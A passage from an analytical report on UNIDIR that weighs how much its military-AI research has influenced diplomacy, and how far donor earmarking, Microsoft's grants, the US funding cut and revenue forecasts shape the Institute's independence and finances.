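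UNIDIR's clearest claim of influence on military AI, made in its report for 2021, is that delegations "extensively referenced" the findings of the tabletop exercises in meetings of the GGE on LAWS. UNIDIR did not name the delegations or identify the statements, so this remains the Institute's own assessment. Even if many delegations cited the findings, that would not show that any state changed its position or that the findings affected an agreed text.

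The Institute's claims are more specific in other fields. In the same report, it noted that two UN cybersecurity groups had recognised its Cyber Policy Portal in reports adopted by consensus. Its report for 2025 describes how research on small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to change the scope of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which states report arms transfers. These are also UNIDIR's own claims, but readers can check them against particular documents or decisions. It makes no comparable claim about its AI research in either report.

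The evidence that UNIDIR had access to the relevant discussions is firmer. In 2025 it briefed an informal meeting of Security Council members on AI and international security. It also submitted a paper on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. The paper is among the First Committee's documents, and its wording closely matches parts of *AI in the Military Domain*. The submission shows that the research reached the diplomats responsible for the subject, but not whether they used it in drafting the next resolution.

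UNIDIR also presented its 2025 conference as an opportunity for researchers, companies and civil society to prepare their responses to the Secretary-General's call for views on military AI. A conference could plausibly affect diplomacy this way, but attendance figures cannot confirm that it did. Comparing the responses with the conference discussions would provide better evidence. The proposed framework for companies will have practical influence only if companies follow it or governments include it in their procurement rules, and UNIDIR's report for 2025 gives no examples of either.

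## Donor influence and dependence on a few governments

Because UNIDIR relies on voluntary contributions, donors could steer its research if they choose the questions it studies. Work could also stop when a donor leaves, depending on how much of the budget that donor provided and how quickly others can replace the money.

### The argument that donors steer the research

The argument about influence has three steps:

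1. Donors restrict most of their money to projects or programmes that they have chosen.
2. Some donors have positions to defend in the talks on military AI.
3. UNIDIR's choice of questions may therefore follow its donors' interests, even if its researchers reach their findings freely.

There is good evidence that donors restrict most of the money they give UNIDIR. In its report for 2013, UNIDIR said that about 85 per cent of its income was earmarked for specific projects. The unearmarked share of donor funds fell from 16 per cent in 2020 to 8 per cent in 2022, 6 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2024, then rose to 7 per cent in 2025.

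Unearmarked funding fell less sharply in dollars than as a share of contributions. It was about $1.0 million for 2020, or 16 per cent of contributions, and UNIDIR reported $677,153 for 2024 and $909,856 for 2025. The share fell mostly because earmarked funding more than doubled between 2020 and 2024.

Soft earmarks, the more flexible kind, rose from 36 per cent of donor revenue in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2025, while tight earmarks fell from 59 to 44 per cent. Applying these shares to each year's total suggests that tightly earmarked money fell by about $2.8 million and softly earmarked money rose by about $1.0 million. The improvement in flexibility therefore came more from the loss of project grants than from new flexible money.

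UNIDIR writes the proposals, so even a donor that earmarks its money tightly may only be choosing among the researchers' ideas. Over time, these choices could still shape the research, because staff learn which subjects attract money. Unearmarked funds could pay for proposals that no donor wants, but UNIDIR also uses them to maintain a reserve of 15 to 20 per cent of its annual budget, and only the surplus is available for research and core functions.

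Some donors have their own interests in military AI policy. Among the 2025 donors, the United States and Russia have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while Austria and Pakistan have called for one. Austria gave $10,649 and Pakistan $5,000, so neither could have paid for much research. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, which gave far more, have an interest in the success of the REAIM summits they founded.

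The evidence that such interests shape UNIDIR's choice of questions is much weaker. While Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, were supporting the programme, UNIDIR published Holland Michel's conclusion that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in unforeseeable ways. This is some evidence that researchers were free to reach unwelcome findings, but it reveals little about how UNIDIR chose the subject.

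The subject of one UNIDIR project outside military AI closely matches China's agenda. According to the United Nations' *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses of Technologies*, UNIDIR leads a $105,092 project on technology cooperation and export controls. Its partner is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and China has promoted a General Assembly resolution on the same theme since 2021. This overlap does not establish who proposed the project or what it will conclude.

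A direct test of donor influence would compare the projects that UNIDIR proposed with those that donors agreed to fund. The Director's reports describe work that UNIDIR has done or plans to do, but not proposals that no donor funded.

In its report for 2023, UNIDIR itself warned that unstable voluntary funding and the decline in unearmarked money threatened the autonomy of its research. UNIDIR had a reason to stress the problem because it was asking for more flexible money at the time, but it also had a reason to play it down, since the warning could lead readers to doubt research that donors had already funded.

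### How far the safeguards help

UNIDIR's legal autonomy does little to address concerns about donor influence. In a 1982 resolution, the UN General Assembly made the Institute autonomous and decided that voluntary contributions from states and public and private organisations would fund its activities. This autonomy mainly limits interference from the rest of the UN. A Director may be free to refuse a grant, but must then find the money elsewhere.

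The Board of Trustees is a more practical check. According to UNIDIR, it oversees the Institute's operations and finances and reviews the annual work plan and budget. In June 2025 it approved the 2026 programme of work, which continued all five research programmes and two major projects. UNIDIR then prepared a conservative budget of $12.6 million and an "aspirational" one of $16.9 million. The Board can influence the general direction, but donors largely determine how much of the additional $4.3 million UNIDIR can spend, and on which subjects.

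Funding from all five permanent members of the Security Council makes it harder to portray UNIDIR as one camp's think tank. But the five provided 24 per cent of contributions in 2024 and only 8 per cent in 2025, so their funding is better evidence of political acceptance than of a balanced mix of donors.

UNIDIR acknowledged in 2013 that its voluntary funds had traditionally come from "only a handful of Member States". The donor list is longer now, but the five largest donors in 2025 (the EU, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Italy) still gave about 60 per cent of the total. If donors' priorities bias the research, the bias is therefore more likely to be European than American, Russian or Chinese. Wanting to keep every major power's support could also make UNIDIR cautious. Losing Russia's $100,000 would hardly affect the budget, but UNIDIR could no longer claim the backing of all five permanent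 members of the Security Council.

### Summit hosts and Microsoft

Donor influence is hard to judge in UNIDIR's regional consultations for the February 2026 REAIM summit, because the Institute was assisting some of its donors with their own diplomatic initiative. Spain, which hosted the summit, and the two founders of the summit series together gave UNIDIR $1.6 million in 2025, about 15 per cent of all contributions. UNIDIR does not report how much of this, if any, paid for the consultations.

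Consultations in support of a summit take for granted that the summit is a good place to discuss military AI. A researcher with no stake in the summit might ask whether it distracts governments from negotiating a treaty. In UNIDIR's favour, the consultations gave states outside the organising group a chance to comment, and UNIDIR also advises the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where a treaty is one possible outcome. The conflict of interest would be easier to judge if public terms of reference showed who set the agenda and whether the hosts could edit the summaries.

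Microsoft's position is more awkward, because it sells cloud computing and AI services to armed forces and could be subject to rules that UNIDIR studies. It gave $200,000 in 2023, $215,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025. In 2025 it gave more than either the United States or France, and more than twice as much as China and Russia combined. UNIDIR describes its fundraising from companies as engagement with "private sector partners", so a company can be both a donor and a partner.

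The conflict of interest is clearest in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a voluntary guideline for companies. Microsoft has an obvious interest in the standards the guideline sets for companies, and perhaps in governments relying on guidelines instead of binding law. However, UNIDIR cannot make binding rules, and it would struggle to write realistic advice for the industry without talking to companies. Microsoft's donations alone are not evidence that it influenced the text.

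UNIDIR adopted guiding principles for working with companies and philanthropic organisations in 2020 and later revised them. The Director's reports mention these principles but do not set out their terms, such as whether a donor may comment on drafts. In 2024 the number of private and other non-state donors rose from two to nine, but they supplied only 2 per cent of donor revenue. Microsoft gave about three-quarters of that amount.

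Company money is therefore a small part of the Institute's income, though it could matter more to the AI work. If all of Microsoft's 2025 contribution went to military AI, it covered roughly 9 to 21 per cent of that work's cost, estimated earlier at roughly $1.2 million to $2.8 million.

### A foundation's grant and the new AI centre

In early 2026, UNIDIR recorded a much larger sum, $1.2 million, from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva (FAGI). That was more than it recorded that quarter from any other donor except the EU. CAGI (2026), Geneva's welcome centre for international organisations, lists FAGI as a public-private partnership. Geneva Solutions (2026), a news outlet, links it to the Rolex foundation and reported that it had approved nine projects worth a total of 13.5 million Swiss francs.

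UNIDIR's donor list does not give a purpose for the grant. One plausible use is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched in Geneva on 17 June 2026. According to Kindora's grant-directory entry, *FAIG Project Funding for International Geneva Adaptation*, the foundation requires applicants to carry out their projects from Geneva and to go beyond their regular activities. A new centre fits these conditions, but other UNIDIR projects, such as Geneva Cyber Week, might fit them too. There is not enough evidence to count the $1.2 million as funding for work on military AI.

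UNIDIR's new AI centre could make it easier to see who funds this work. The centre covers all the Institute's work on AI and security, according to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), so a government that supports it is funding work on AI rather than general work on cybersecurity or quantum technology. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy among the donor countries of the new Centre of Excellence* (2026) lists Italy as a donor, but only part of Italy's $699,301 contribution for early 2026 may have gone to the centre.

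UNIDIR's call for contributions to its June 2026 AI conference stayed open until 24 May, less than four weeks before the event. UNIDIR set no minimum contribution and offered to display donors' logos on the event's web page. The money was for extras, such as publicity, publications and help for experts to attend in person. These terms offered sponsors visibility rather than a say in the programme, and they suggest that the conference could go ahead without sponsors' money.

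### The loss of American money

The United States is the clearest example of what happens when a large donor withdraws. Its funding freeze in early 2025 immediately affected six positions, according to UNIDIR, or about one in twelve of the institute's posts at the end of 2024. American contributions fell by 92 per cent in 2025, to about $150,000. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States in 2025, twice as much as it received for that year. The Director's reports do not explain the refund or identify the programmes in which the six people worked.

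The Security and Technology Programme still grew in 2025, because UNIDIR had made and funded its new appointments in late 2024, before the freeze. Money carried over from earlier years gave the Institute time to adjust but did not replace the lost income.

UNIDIR reduced its planned spending on grants for 2025 by about $0.4 million after the "unexpected suspension" of a biological weapons database project. It did not say whether a donor's withdrawal caused the suspension.

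To save money, UNIDIR stopped creating new posts, capped appointments to vacant posts at three months and allowed only essential travel. The head of the Security and Technology Programme moved to New York in early 2025 and took over important parts of the vacant post of liaison officer, which left less time for the programme.

UNIDIR has not budgeted for a 2026 pay rise for its researchers, most of whom have contracts in dollars. The weaker dollar has reduced the value of their salaries in Geneva, and UNIDIR acknowledges that this makes it harder to keep the best people. Losing experienced researchers could eventually do more damage than cancelling a single project.

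### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

UNIDIR's forecasts suggest that its revenue will fall, but its recent forecasts have been too low. The table compares each year's actual revenue with the forecasts UNIDIR published during that year.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.3 million | $12.9 million |
| 2024 | $10.5 million | $14.3 million |
| 2025 | $10.4 million | $12.7 million |

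Longer-range forecasts have been even less reliable. In July 2025 UNIDIR expected revenue of $5.7 million for 2026. A year later it expected $14.1 million, slightly more than its planned spending of $14.0 million.

UNIDIR forecasts revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million for 2027. The $4.2 million deficit would reduce its funds to $6.4 million, enough for about five months. UNIDIR describes this as a conservative scenario, and it is better read as a warning about what could happen without new agreements than as a prediction.

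The forecasts also don't show how much UNIDIR depends on individual donors. The EU's $3.2 million for early 2026 is about a quarter of the contributions UNIDIR expects for the whole year. Losing a donor of that size would be a greater shock than the American withdrawal.

### The case for a larger subvention

The main remedy UNIDIR proposes is a larger subvention from the UN's regular budget. In its report for 2013, UNIDIR claimed that the subvention guaranteed the Director's independence. The idea is that officials whose salaries do not depend on donors can more easily turn down unsuitable money. The Board of Trustees has long supported an increase, and UNIDIR reported that it had requested one for 2016 and 2017.

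In the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states invited the Secretary-General to assess the Institute's financial needs. The Office for Disarmament Affairs carried out the assessment in December 2024 and concluded that the subvention should pay for five more posts: the Deputy Director, the head of communications and the heads of three research programmes, including Security and Technology.

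The five posts would probably cost less than $1.7 million a year, assuming that the Deputy Director costs no more than the Director does now and that each of the other four costs no more than the Executive Officer, whose grade is higher than theirs. Even with this increase, the subvention would be well below the limit in UNIDIR's statute.

The change would let the programme's head refuse a grant without risking their own salary. Voluntary contributions would still fund 19.5 of the programme's 20.5 posts, including those of almost everyone who does the research.

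The UN's regular budget is under pressure too. UNIDIR received its 2025 subvention only late in the year, and it is seeking an exemption from a 20 per cent cut that would reduce the 2026 subvention to $629,154. That is about $89,000 less than the combined cost of the Director and the Executive Officer in 2025, which was $718,582.
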